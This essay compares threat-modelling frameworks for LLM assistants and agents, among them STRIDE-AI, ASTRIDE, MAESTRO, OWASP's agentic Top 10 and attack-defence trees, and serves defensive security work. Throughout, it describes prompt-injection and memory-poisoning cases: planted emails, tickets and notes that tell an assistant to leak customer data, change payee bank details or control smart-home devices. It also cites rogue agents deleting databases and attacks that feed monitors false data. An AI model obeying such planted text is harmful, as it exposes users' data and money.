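Mauri and Damiani introduced the first STRIDE-AI in 2021 for machine-learning systems in general. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, set out a longer version. The analyst lists the assets at each stage of a model's life, from raw data to the deployed model, then takes four steps for each asset:

1. State what the asset is for and what it must not do.
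2. List the ways it could fail. Labelled training data fails, for example, if someone changes enough of the labels.
3. Decide which security property each failure would break.
4. Look up the matching STRIDE threat. A loss of integrity, for example, corresponds to tampering.

The first two steps come from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers have long used for aircraft and other products. For the third, Mauri and Damiani redefined six security properties to suit machine learning. For example, a training set is confidential if someone observing a model trained on it can learn no more about any record than they could if that record had been replaced with a random one before training.

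They applied the method to a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. An attacker could tamper with its training data by adding false readings or by changing the labels on real ones. Cards at the power stations sign the readings, which stops the first attack but not the second, because the company adds the labels afterwards.

The definitions fit email assistants and retrieval-augmented systems less well. Authorisation means only authorised parties can give the model inputs, but anyone who knows the owner's address can send an email assistant a message. Confidentiality means using the model reveals nothing except its input and output, but in a retrieval-augmented system the input may include a salary file the user has no right to see.

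The second STRIDE-AI has no connection with the first beyond its name and its use of STRIDE. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, gave all six categories new meanings for generative AI. Taken literally, most of these meanings leave out ordinary threats that an assistant still faces:

| Category | New meaning | An ordinary threat it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A fake service poses as a trusted model | A stranger forges an email's sender |
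| Tampering | An attacker poisons the training data or the model | An attacker edits a document in the store |
| Repudiation | Nobody can trace an output to its source | A user denies approving a payment |
| Information disclosure | Repeated questions recover training data | The retriever returns a file the user may not read |
| Denial of service | Costly inputs exhaust the computing power | A flood of messages fills the mailbox |
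| Elevation of privilege | A prompt gets around the model's safety training | A tool's credential allows too much |

A team should therefore add the new meanings to the old ones instead of replacing them.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on a retrieval-augmented chatbot that answered questions about a company's products and also read customers' emails. They identified the emails as a critical entry point and indirect prompt injection as a likely attack, which they classed as elevation of privilege. They then removed markup from retrieved documents and wrapped each email in tags marking it as an email. Fewer attacks then succeeded in their small test, but a model can still ignore the tags.

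Redefining elevation of privilege as getting around the model's training may have encouraged fixes that strengthen the model's instructions. In one example, a planted email told the chatbot to make the sender an administrator and print the user database. Under the older meaning, an analyst would first check whether a product chatbot had the authority to do either of these things, and remove that authority if it did.

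### A seventh category: ASTRIDE

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. The new category covers prompt injection, context poisoning (planting misleading text in an agent's context or memory), unsafe tool use, and subversion of the agent's reasoning.

ASTRIDE is also an automated tool. Three image-reading models each examine a diagram of the system and list threats, the affected components and possible fixes. A fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, combines their lists into one threat model. Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 computer-generated diagrams with the threats already marked. In one example, a model detected only prompt injection before this training, but afterwards it also detected context poisoning and unsafe tool use.

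The new category, A, is a helpful reminder, but it mixes causes with effects. Prompt injection is a way to take control of an agent, and unsafe tool use is something the agent may then do. If the agent uses a tool to send out a customer's file, the incident is also information disclosure. An analyst who puts the whole incident under A may forget to check the tool's permissions.

### One planted ticket under each version

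Suppose a company's assistant answers questions from an archive of support tickets. A customer submits a ticket with a hidden instruction to include other customers' addresses in the next reply. The versions classify this threat differently:

| Version | Category | Reason | Fixes it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagaraja and Bahsi | Tampering | Outside text changes what the model does | Filter inputs and train the model |
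| Mauri and Damiani | Tampering or elevation of privilege | Depends on whether the customer was allowed to add the text | Control who can write to the archive |
| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | Elevation of privilege | The text gets around the model's safeguards | Clean and mark retrieved text |
| Bandara and colleagues | Agent-specific attack | It is prompt injection through a poisoned context | Check the context and restrict tool access |

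The second row is an interpretation, because Mauri and Damiani's list of assets has no entry for retrieved documents. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* differs again, placing prompt injection under spoofing and information disclosure.

The STRIDE category assigned to injection matters little if the analyst has already found the threat, but it can affect where they look. STRIDE per element checks for elevation of privilege only at processes, so an analyst who files injection under that category will examine the model. An analyst who files it under tampering will also examine the archive and the retriever, because tampering applies to data stores and data flows as well. It may be possible to stop the ticket earlier at those points.

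The term "tampering" can be misleading too, because it usually means an unauthorised change. The customer was allowed to submit the ticket, and nobody altered it afterwards. A digital signature would confirm that the ticket was genuine, but the model could still follow the instructions in it.

A ticket containing a false fact is harder to classify. If it describes a generous refund policy that doesn't exist, the assistant may repeat the policy to other customers. This is context poisoning in ASTRIDE. It doesn't fit well into any category in the 2026 STRIDE-AI, because nobody has poisoned the training data or bypassed the safety training. An analyst who relied only on that version's new category definitions could miss the threat.

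It is better to record the whole path before assigning a category. An entry might read, "A customer's ticket enters the archive, the retriever gives it to the model, and the model sends other customers' addresses to whoever asked." Two analysts who disagree about the category can still agree on that description and on where to break the path.

### Three methods that start from assets

Three other methods from 2024 organise threat modelling around the parts of an AI system that need protection or that an attacker could target. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes all three and applies them to a small company's email-processing system.

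| Method | What the analyst draws | What the analyst lists |
|---|---|---|
| AI-as-a-Service framework | A data-flow diagram | Assets grouped as data, model, environment or process, with STRIDE threats and fixes for each group |
| ADMIn | A similar diagram | Attacks on datasets, the model and its inputs, then priorities and fixes |
| ThreatFinderAI | A diagram made from labelled AI symbols | The main asset and security goal, then the threats and controls worth keeping from those the tool suggests |

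Gülen and colleagues' AI-as-a-Service framework extends STRIDE with attacks from machine-learning research, such as copying a model or working out whether a particular record was in its training data. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found nothing in the framework that corresponds to prompt injection. This is a serious gap for an assistant that reads email.

*ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024) combines a model of how developers build AI software with a classification of attacks. The name stands for attacks on dataset, model and input. The method includes prompt injection and is easy to remember, but its section on attacks on models is less useful to a company that rents its model.

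ThreatFinderAI automates more of the work. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, divide the process into seven steps:

1. Choose the most important asset and security goal.
2. Draw the system with the tool's 72 symbols for AI assets. The drawing should include the collection of training data even if another company did it.
3. Let the tool extract the assets from the drawing.
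4. Let it look up threats to those assets in catalogues from OWASP, the EU's cybersecurity agency and MITRE, a US non-profit.
5. Review the suggestions and keep the relevant ones.
6. Choose controls.
7. Estimate the remaining risk in money.

The test case was a law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The firm chose customer data as its main asset and confidentiality as its goal. The tool found ten assets, and the confidentiality filter reduced these to four: customer information, case files, the model's input and its output. The analyst then concentrated on customer information and removed threats from the development stage, which left three threats: customer data could leak through the prompt, appear in a letter, or leave the customer database. The suggested controls included anonymising data before it reached the model and having a person review each letter.

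This result is sensible, but the filters removed an important source, the case files. The analyst set them aside because they came from an outside service and were not critical to the firm. Their outside origin is a reason to examine them more closely, since an opponent's document in a case file could contain an instruction to the model. None of the three remaining threats was prompt injection. A method that starts from valuable assets therefore also needs a source register, because an attacker may enter through data that the owner doesn't value.

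### LINDDUN for privacy

LINDDUN does for privacy roughly what STRIDE does for security. Deng and colleagues published it in 2011, and its name comes from seven types of threat. They could arise in an email assistant as follows:

| Threat type | What goes wrong | Example in an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Someone connects separate pieces of data about a person | Notes from several conversations add up to a health history |
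| Identifying | Someone works out who a person is | A summary omits a patient's name but includes a rare job title |
| Non-repudiation | A person can't deny something they should be able to deny | A log proves that an employee asked about union membership |
| Detecting | Someone learns that data exists without reading it | "I can't show you that disciplinary file" reveals that there is one |
| Data disclosure | The system collects, keeps or shares too much personal data | The software sends whole email threads to the model's provider |
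| Unawareness | People don't know about the processing or can't control it | A correspondent doesn't know that an AI reads his messages |
| Non-compliance | The processing breaks the law or the owner's policy | The assistant keeps notes after their legal deletion date |

The analyst draws a data-flow diagram, checks each part for the seven types of threat, and then chooses ways to reduce the threats found. Most of the examples don't require an attacker, because the system can harm someone's privacy while working as its owner intended.

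Nagaraja and Bahsi left the threats of linking and identifying out of their healthcare analysis and recommended a method like LINDDUN for those threats. Their diagram shows how security and privacy can conflict. Missing logs are a threat under STRIDE because someone could submit a malicious query and deny it, but complete logs are also a threat under LINDDUN because they can prove that a patient asked about an embarrassing illness. A team that uses both methods has to decide what the logs should record, who may read them and when to delete them.

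Applying LINDDUN to an AI system is easy to confuse with using AI to carry out a LINDDUN analysis. PILLAR, which Bandara and colleagues list among related tools, uses a language model to help with the analysis, and that model need not be part of the system being analysed.

### PASTA for business risk

PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, starts from what the business could lose. It has seven stages, shown here for the finance assistant that can search files, update the supplier list and pay invoices:

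1. Define the business objectives: pay the right suppliers and keep salaries private.
2. Define the technical scope: the mailbox, file search, supplier list and payment tool.
3. Break the application into components, data flows and trust boundaries.
4. Analyse the likely threats, such as criminals who send false invoices.
5. Look for weaknesses those criminals could use. Here, the model can change a supplier's bank details.
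6. Model and simulate attacks, for example by sending test emails that ask for such a change.
7. Estimate the remaining risk and choose controls.

STRIDE would class both a changed bank account and a changed meeting time as tampering, which does not show which matters more. PASTA's first stage, which defines business objectives, gives the team a reason to spend most of its effort on the bank account. Its sixth stage, which simulates attacks, is also useful for language models because it is hard to predict from a diagram whether a model will follow the instructions in a particular email.

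The last stage depends on estimates that may be little better than guesses. ThreatFinderAI ends with a similar step. The law firm's experts estimated that the firm might lose customers over a data leak up to five times in ten years, at a cost of 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. The tool ran 100,000 simulations and gave a median loss of about 1.8 million francs. This looks too high, because even five losses at the middle of the range would total only 1.5 million. A team should check such figures by hand before using them to approve or reject a system.

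### Is STRIDE enough for agents?

Bandara and colleagues argue that STRIDE is poorly suited to agents because it has no built-in entries for prompt injection or poisoned memory, and depends on experts to inspect each system by hand. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also consider it insufficient for generative AI. The security company Bishop Fox argues in a post, *Taking Maestro in Stride*, that an agent doesn't fit any one row of the STRIDE table because it can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time.

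Yet the same post says that AI "doesn't break STRIDE". Bishop Fox describes an AI travel agent that only looks up approved vendors and employees' travel profiles, and argues that replacing it with an ordinary program would barely change the threats. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* also builds on conventional security practice, on the grounds that ordinary flaws make attacks on AI easier. The Shostack + Associates whitepaper on LLM threats likewise says that data-flow diagrams need no extension.

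Bishop Fox's travel example is too favourable to STRIDE. If a profile has a free-text field, an employee could write an instruction there that the agent might follow but an ordinary program would not. The threat still fits under tampering, but an analyst who treated the agent as an ordinary program would probably miss it.

Drawing the agent's parts separately in the diagram can resolve the objection about roles, because each part then has one type and one set of checks. Separating the parts also helps with ASTRIDE, because analysts can't use its extra category to find a boundary that is missing from the diagram.

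However, a team with a good diagram still needs to know the attacks. Nagaraja and Bahsi fitted indirect prompt injection into the original six categories, but they started with a list of known attacks from MITRE and OWASP. Someone who had never heard of prompt injection would be unlikely to think of it from the word "tampering". STRIDE therefore seems adequate for organising attacks on an agent, provided the team also has an up-to-date threat catalogue.

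Checking one element at a time can miss an attack that depends on several elements, such as the GitHub leak. A team therefore also needs source-to-sink analysis, whichever version of STRIDE it uses. Bishop Fox recommends combining STRIDE with MAESTRO, a framework that divides an AI system into seven layers.

STRIDE also has no natural category for an agent's own mistakes. Bishop Fox's travel agent might book a flight for the wrong employee, or choose the wrong year because the tickets are cheaper. Neither error involves an attacker, so a team has to look for such errors separately and limit their cost, for example with a maximum price per flight.

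## What do the frameworks written for agents add?

A team that uses STRIDE for an agent still has to find out what attackers do to agents. Since early 2025, several groups have published frameworks to help with this. The material consists of procedures for analysing a system and catalogues of threats to look for. A team needs a procedure to find where its particular assistant accepts text from strangers, and a catalogue to learn about attacks it may not have heard of, such as memory poisoning.

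### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) combines a procedure with a catalogue. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published it in February 2025. Its creator, Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that older methods such as STRIDE and PASTA don't deal adequately with agents that act unpredictably, drift from their goals or interact with other agents. MAESTRO sorts the parts of a system into seven layers and lists threats for each:

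| Layer | What it contains | One of its threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document indexes and retrieval | Someone plants malicious data in the retrieval process |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software used to build the agent | A library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | An attacker moves from one server to other systems |
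| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Logs expose sensitive data |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across all the other layers, including AI agents that do security work | An attacker takes over an agent that should detect attacks |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Business applications, users and other agents | Someone manipulates an agent into misusing its tools |

The analysis has six steps:

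1. Break the system into components and assign them to the layers.
2. Go through each layer's threat list and adapt it to the system.
3. Look for threats that cross layers.
4. Estimate the likelihood and impact of each threat.
5. Plan how to deal with the most serious ones.
6. Carry out the plan, watch for new threats and update the model.

The layers help most with parts of the system that a team might leave off its diagram. Monitoring, for example, has its own layer, and one threat there is that an attacker feeds the monitoring system false data to hide an attack. A team that listed only its assistant's sources and tools could easily overlook this threat.

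The catalogue is weaker on prompt injection, the main threat to an email assistant. Its seven lists contain 50 threats but do not name it. The term appears only later, in an example about a chatbot and malicious prompts. An experienced analyst could classify a planted email as "agent goal manipulation" in Layer 7, but a beginner who relied on the lists might miss it.

In Huang's example of a cross-layer threat, an attacker uses a flaw in a server (Layer 4) to get into a running agent and plant data in its store (Layer 2). The data corrupts the model at its next update (Layer 1). The theft of Maya's files through a planted email would also cross layers, since the email's text enters as data, the agent's software acts on it and a tool sends the files out.

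Huang names five kinds of cross-layer threat, including supply chain attacks and data leakage, but gives no method for finding them. Seven layers make 21 pairs, and a team that checked every pair would still need to know which way data flows between its two layers. Source-to-sink analysis starts from that information, so it seems a better way to do step 3.

The Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* (2026) on 22 June. It has ten layers in three operational domains. Several layers cut across the others and cover governance, safety, monitoring and identity management. The extra attention to identity is welcome, but the Alliance still labelled the document as open for peer review in late September, so a team with a finished threat model has little reason to renumber it to match yet.

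### MAESTRO applied to a network monitor

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) applied the seven-layer version to an agent they had built to monitor a computer network. The agent captures traffic, and a language model looks for anomalies and suggests responses. The agent also keeps a file of past attacks, which it uses to decide how long to record traffic.

One paper lists ten threats and scores each from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and exploitability, then multiplies the three scores. Resource exhaustion got the maximum of 27. Knowledge base poisoning got 9, the joint lowest score, because it scored only 1 for exploitability.

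They then tested two of the threats. In the first test, they replayed recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets per second. The agent normally updated its dashboard every seven or eight seconds, but the gap grew to more than 13 seconds. (The paper gives other figures in places, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain.)

The second test added 20 false reports of serious attacks to the history file. The agent concluded that the network was under heavy attack and recorded traffic for much longer than its usual 34 seconds or so. This produced a huge file that slowed detection and used a lot of memory and processing power.

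Zambare and colleagues take the results to confirm that MAESTRO works in practice. The second test does support looking across layers, because false data in one part of the system overloaded another. An analyst who looked only at the history file might have expected wrong conclusions but not a slow server.

But STRIDE would also have suggested both threats, since flooding the agent is denial of service and adding false entries to a file is tampering. The study didn't compare the two methods, so it can't show that MAESTRO finds more. The team also edited the history file by hand, so the study doesn't show how an attacker would get access to it.

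The second test also casts doubt on the scores. Zambare and colleagues call it a "low-effort, high-impact attack", but they classed it as knowledge base poisoning, which they had rated hard to exploit. An exploitability rating of 3 would have raised the score for knowledge base poisoning from 9 to 27, level with the top threat.

### OWASP's lists and a separate procedure

In February 2025, OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative published a catalogue of 15 agentic threats, numbered T1 to T15. They include memory poisoning, tool misuse and overwhelming a human reviewer with requests. In April it published a guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems, which organises the threats by MAESTRO layer.

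The GitHub project agentic-threat-modeling has since turned this material into a playbook that keeps the procedure separate from the catalogue. Its ten phases cover the business context, architecture, likely attackers, trust boundaries, asset movement, threats, fixes, a check of the code, remaining risk and documentation.

In the playbook, a team works out trust boundaries and data flows before it looks at any threat list. This order improves on Huang's six steps, which don't mention either. The catalogue may be too long for a small team, though, because it adds 32 threats and 12 "blindspot" vectors to OWASP's original 15. The project also warns that its numbering may diverge from OWASP's later editions. The playbook has a 30-minute version for a first attempt.

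OWASP produced a much shorter list in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released on 9 December after work with more than 100 experts. It is separate from the Top 10 for LLM applications, where excessive agency appears. Most of the examples below come from slides by Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the initiative:

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes the agent's goal | An assistant asked to summarise an email thread sends it to an outsider |
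| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Told to "clean old items", it deletes valid records |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent gains authority that it should not have | A powerful token leaks to a less privileged agent |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The agent loads a malicious or altered component | A new version of an email tool copies every message to a stranger |
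| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Auto-GPT runs a script from a web page and the script escapes its isolated environment |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False notes or documents influence later work | Text planted in Gemini's memory distorts its answers weeks later |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | A fake agent copies a real one's description and receives its messages |
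| ASI08 Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | A false alarm leads several defence agents to shut down a network |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A person trusts the agent too much | A finance worker approves a payment that the agent wrongly calls safe |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent departs from its intended purpose | A coding agent invents a task and deletes a database |

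The list is short enough to go through in one meeting, and it includes several threats that are easy to miss in a diagram of a single assistant. But the entries overlap, and the choice of category can lead a team to the wrong fix. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the GitHub attack as their example of ASI04, the supply chain entry. The server in that attack was genuine, so checking where it came from would not have revealed the weakness, which was the user's overly broad credential.

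### ATFAA, ATLAS and Microsoft's failure modes

Three other catalogues organise the threats differently. The Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents (ATFAA), which Vineeth Sai Narajala and Om Narayan published in April 2025, groups nine threats by the property of the agent that makes them possible. The five groups cover the agent's reasoning, its persistence over time, its actions, its trust relationships and the people or systems that supervise it. The supervision group is unusual because it includes attacks that flood reviewers with so many alerts that they miss the important one.

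MITRE's ATLAS catalogue groups attack techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out. Since 2025, MITRE has added techniques for attacking agents, including poisoning an agent's context, changing its configuration and using its tools to send out data. Grouping techniques by stage suits an analyst who wants to describe a whole attack, because the analyst can follow a planted email from its arrival to the theft of data.

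Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failure modes, by Bryan and colleagues, separates security failures from safety failures, which can happen without an attacker. It also separates failures that are new with agents from those already known in other AI systems. The safety failures include some mistakes that STRIDE leaves out, such as an agent misinterpreting its instructions.

### One poisoned memory in each framework

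Suppose a criminal emails Maya's assistant and asks it to remember that a supplier has changed its bank account. The assistant saves a note, and three weeks later it uses the new account to prepare a payment. The frameworks would classify the planted note as follows:

| Framework | Name of the threat | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO, version 1 | No exact match; the nearest are data tampering and compromised retrieval | Layer 2, data operations |
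| OWASP's 15 threats | Memory poisoning | T1 |
| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | Memory and context poisoning | ASI06 |
| ATFAA | Knowledge and memory poisoning, and belief loops | Persistence over time |
| MITRE ATLAS | AI agent context poisoning, under "memory" | Persistence |
| Microsoft's taxonomy | Memory poisoning and theft | Known security failures |

Five of the six have an entry that mentions memory, so a team using any of those five would probably think of the attack. This is an advantage over STRIDE. Sotiropoulos also explains that the threat is growing because companies increasingly adapt agents by giving them memories instead of training them further. False information that an attacker once had to put in the training data can therefore now enter while the agent is running.

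MAESTRO gives the least consistent results. Zambare and colleagues put memory manipulation in Layer 1 in one table and Layer 3 in another. When they tested a poisoned memory file, they classed it as knowledge base poisoning, whose main layer is Layer 2. Four of their ten threats changed main layer between the two tables, so different teams are unlikely to agree on where a threat belongs.

Maya's team should record the attack's path as well as its category, just as it should with STRIDE. The path shows that the payment tool relies on a note a stranger can plant, so the software should reject bank details that come from email, whichever framework the team uses.

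### Do layers help if attacks follow the data?

MAESTRO's layers group components by the kind of technology they use, but an attack follows data from one component to another. Two components in the same layer may deserve very different amounts of trust. For example, Layer 2 contains both a folder that only Maya can edit and an archive of customers' tickets.

Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, defend MAESTRO's layers, arguing that STRIDE describes what can go wrong at one component, while MAESTRO shows how a problem spreads through an agent's planning, tools and memory. They added the layers to TITO, a program that scans source code for threats, and tried it on an assistant that could run commands, edit files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications.

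TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. One threat was an unchecked path from the user's message through the model to the tools, which could let an attacker who hijacked the model run commands on the server and send data out. The assistant also saved its conversations, so a planted instruction could influence later ones. Leath and Huang report that findings that would normally look minor proved serious once they considered each finding's place in the chain.

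This result is useful, but it is weak evidence that the layers help find attacks. TITO found the path by following data through the code, and the layer numbers mainly describe the path afterwards. Leath and Huang don't report what TITO found on the same assistant without MAESTRO. Leath developed TITO and Huang created MAESTRO, so both have an interest in the result. TITO covers only Layers 1 to 3 in depth, because the others depend on information that isn't in the code.

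The layers have also changed meaning. Leath and Huang describe Layer 4 as where tools interact with their environment. In Huang's 2025 text, Layer 4 contains servers and cloud services, and tool misuse belongs to Layer 7. It makes sense to keep the data-flow diagram as the main record and use the layers as a checklist at the end, especially for infrastructure and monitoring.

Leath and Huang suggest repeating the analysis whenever the code changes, which is valuable whether or not the layers are. TITO can compare the threats before and after a proposed change and show the developer only the new ones. If someone gives an assistant a payment tool, the team sees the added risk before the tool goes live, whereas a threat model written once at the start of the project would miss it.

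### Do the catalogues reflect real attacks?

Many people in the field are tired of new frameworks. Resilient Cyber's *Orchestrating Agentic AI Securely* anticipates the complaint that MAESTRO is "yet another framework" and answers that agents have features the older methods don't address. Its author is a friend of Huang's, but this is a fair reason to have some framework for agents. It doesn't justify having six that give the same attack different names.

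OWASP has tried to reduce the confusion with a crosswalk, a table showing which entries in different frameworks correspond. OWASP's *Resources Library* describes it as mapping 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to outside security and compliance frameworks. This saves a company from repeating its analysis for each auditor, but it doesn't settle which entry is right when an attack fits several.

The agreement between the catalogues is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people helped to write several of them. Microsoft's taxonomy cites OWASP's threat list, and the taxonomy's lead author, Peter Bryan, sits on the board that reviews OWASP's agentic work. Huang has contributed to OWASP's list for LLM applications, and OWASP's multi-agent guide builds on MAESTRO. Six lists include memory poisoning, but because of this overlap they are not six independent findings that it matters.

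A more basic objection is that the categories came from experts' opinions about what might happen. OWASP's best reply is its 2026 work matching the categories to incidents. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the 2025 edition of OWASP's report on agentic security described plausible threats. The 2026 edition, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, links nearly every category to published software flaws, vendors' warnings or reported breaches.

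Some of these incidents are serious. In March 2026, attackers put a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to communicate with language models. The malicious versions were downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours they were available. In another case, a flaw in the coding tool Cursor let an attacker alter the environment in which commands on its safe list ran. Cursor ran those commands without asking the user, so the list made the attack easier.

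OWASP also publishes regular round-ups. According to its summary, the July to September 2026 round-up matches each incident to both of OWASP's Top 10 lists. SC Media reports that many of the risks in the first-quarter round-up came from misconfiguration, excessive permissions and design flaws rather than traditional software bugs. This finding fits the GitHub case and is a good reason to spend time on the tool-authority register.

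Matching incidents to the categories shows that most of the categories describe things that happen, which answers part of the objection. It can't show how often they happen, because OWASP selects the incidents and doesn't claim to cover them all. The second-quarter round-up had only six cases. Broad categories are also easy to match to an incident after the event. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten agentic entries, so one successful injection could count as evidence for several of them.

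Incident counts don't determine the rankings either. OWASP (2026) says its latest list for LLM applications draws on research into thousands of real incidents. Yet Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year in a row, despite relatively few recorded cases. They may well be right, since many victims may never notice an attack. But the ranking rests partly on judgement, and a team shouldn't copy it as an estimate of its own risks.

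The incidents also come disproportionately from coding agents, which make up 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks. The workflow program n8n had the most security advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22. These figures partly reflect how many people use and examine each product. Email assistants have different tools and receive far more text from strangers, so having few recorded incidents in a category is not a good reason to leave it out of their threat models.

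## How are threats ranked and turned into controls?

A diagram and a threat catalogue usually produce more threats than a team can deal with at once, so the team has to rank them. Teams usually estimate how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, then combine the two. For an LLM system, harm is easier to estimate than likelihood, because the registers of tools and data already show what a hijacked model could reach.

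Likelihood is harder to estimate. An attack that works once on ordinary software will usually work again, but a model may ignore a planted instruction nine times and follow it the tenth, because its output is partly random. The success rate also depends on the wording of the attack and the rest of the context window. Even a team that knows the success rate for one attempt doesn't know how likely the attacker is to succeed eventually, because the attacker decides how often to try.

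### From one attempt to many

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If n attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.05%, about the rate for attacks typed directly into the chat with GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of at least one success is about 39% in 1,000 attempts and 99% in 10,000. It reaches 50% after roughly 1,390 attempts. Halving p doubles the number of attempts needed for the same chance of success, which takes little extra effort if the attacker sends them by email.

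Real attempts are not independent. The formula overstates the risk from an attacker who keeps sending the same message. Suppose the 0.05% comes from one message in 2,000 that always works, while the others never do. An attacker who picks one message at random and sends it 1,000 times still has only a 0.05% chance of success. The formula also understates the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure, because p rises over successive attempts.

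If 10,000 users of the same assistant each receive one message, the expected number of successes is np = 5, whether or not the attempts are independent. But the users share a model, so a message that works on one user will probably work on others. As a result, most campaigns might hijack nobody and a rare one might hijack thousands. For a valuable target, it is safer to assume that the attacker will adapt and to treat the formula as a rough lower estimate.

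### Attack-defence trees

An attack-defence tree starts from the attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it, with possible defences attached to each step. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) drew three such trees for the healthcare assistant they had earlier analysed with STRIDE. The attacker's goals were to interfere with medical procedures, leak patient records and make the records unavailable.

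They scored each step with part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The exploitability of a step is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

where the four factors cover how close the attacker must get, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user must do something. A higher E means an easier attack. For most steps, they borrowed the values from a published flaw in other software that resembled the step.

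If an attacker can choose between several steps, the tree takes the highest E, because he will pick the easiest. If he needs all of them, it takes the lowest. The calculation for prompt injection aimed at medical procedures goes as follows:

1. The attacker first needs control of what reaches the model. The five routes are a hijacked account (2.84), a hijacked computer (3.89), a malicious user (2.84), a stolen key (2.07) and an intercepted connection (2.22). The highest is 3.89.
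2. He then injects a prompt, directly or indirectly. Both can be done over the network, with low complexity, no privileges and no help from a user, so E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.
3. He needs both stages, so the path scores the lower of the two, again 3.89.
4. The impact of altered medical advice is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60.
5. The total is 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5, a high score.

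Nagaraja and Bahsi then changed the factors to represent different defences and recalculated the score. Cost is on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Defences | E, gaining control | E, injection | Final score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Tie each session to the user's device | 2.84 | 3.89 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five routes | 1.62 | 2.22 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean the model's input and mark which parts are data | 3.89 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
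| Harden all five routes and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

The tree shows why securing one route achieves little while others stay open. The scores are less useful for ranking threats, since 13 of the 15 branches in the three trees scored 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge this clustering and recommend using the scores mainly to compare defences.

Even that comparison can mislead for an email assistant, because the tree lacks the simplest route, in which a stranger sends a message. Adding it as a sixth route, with E = 3.89, exposes a flaw in the method, which rates the injection as complex if at least half of the routes are complex. Hardening the original five routes would produce a tie and cut the score from 7.5 to 5.9, although none of those defences affects a stranger's email. A team should score the email route as a separate branch.

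### The Gemini risk assessment

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) adapts a method from the car industry to Google's Gemini assistants. It describes 14 attacks that begin with an email, calendar invitation or shared document, most of which the researchers demonstrated on their own accounts. In one, a planted instruction made Gemini open the windows of a flat through its smart-home controls.

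Their method rates impact in four areas (money, daily operations, safety and privacy) and keeps the worst rating. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. For most of the attacks, the scores under their criteria are:

| Factor | Score before defences | Score assumed after defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3: a laptop | 1: a cluster of specialised processors |
| Expertise | 2: a computing graduate | 1: a PhD-level AI specialist |
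| Opportunity | 3: any time | 3: any time |
| Knowledge | 2: the victim's email address | 0: how the assistant works inside |
| Preparation | 3: under a day | 0: several months |
| User's part | 2: a common request, such as "what are my next events?" | 2: the same |
| **Average** | **2.5: very likely** | **1.17: unlikely** |

A grid then combines the likelihood and impact ratings into a risk level. Stealing emails is "very likely" and has a critical effect on privacy, so the risk is critical. Deleting a calendar event is just as likely but easy to reverse, so the risk is medium.

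Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, but their list gives ten out of 14, or 71%. The higher figure may count video streaming twice, since it has two entries in their table, which would make 11 out of 15. The ranking depends almost entirely on impact, because 13 of the 14 attacks received the same likelihood rating.

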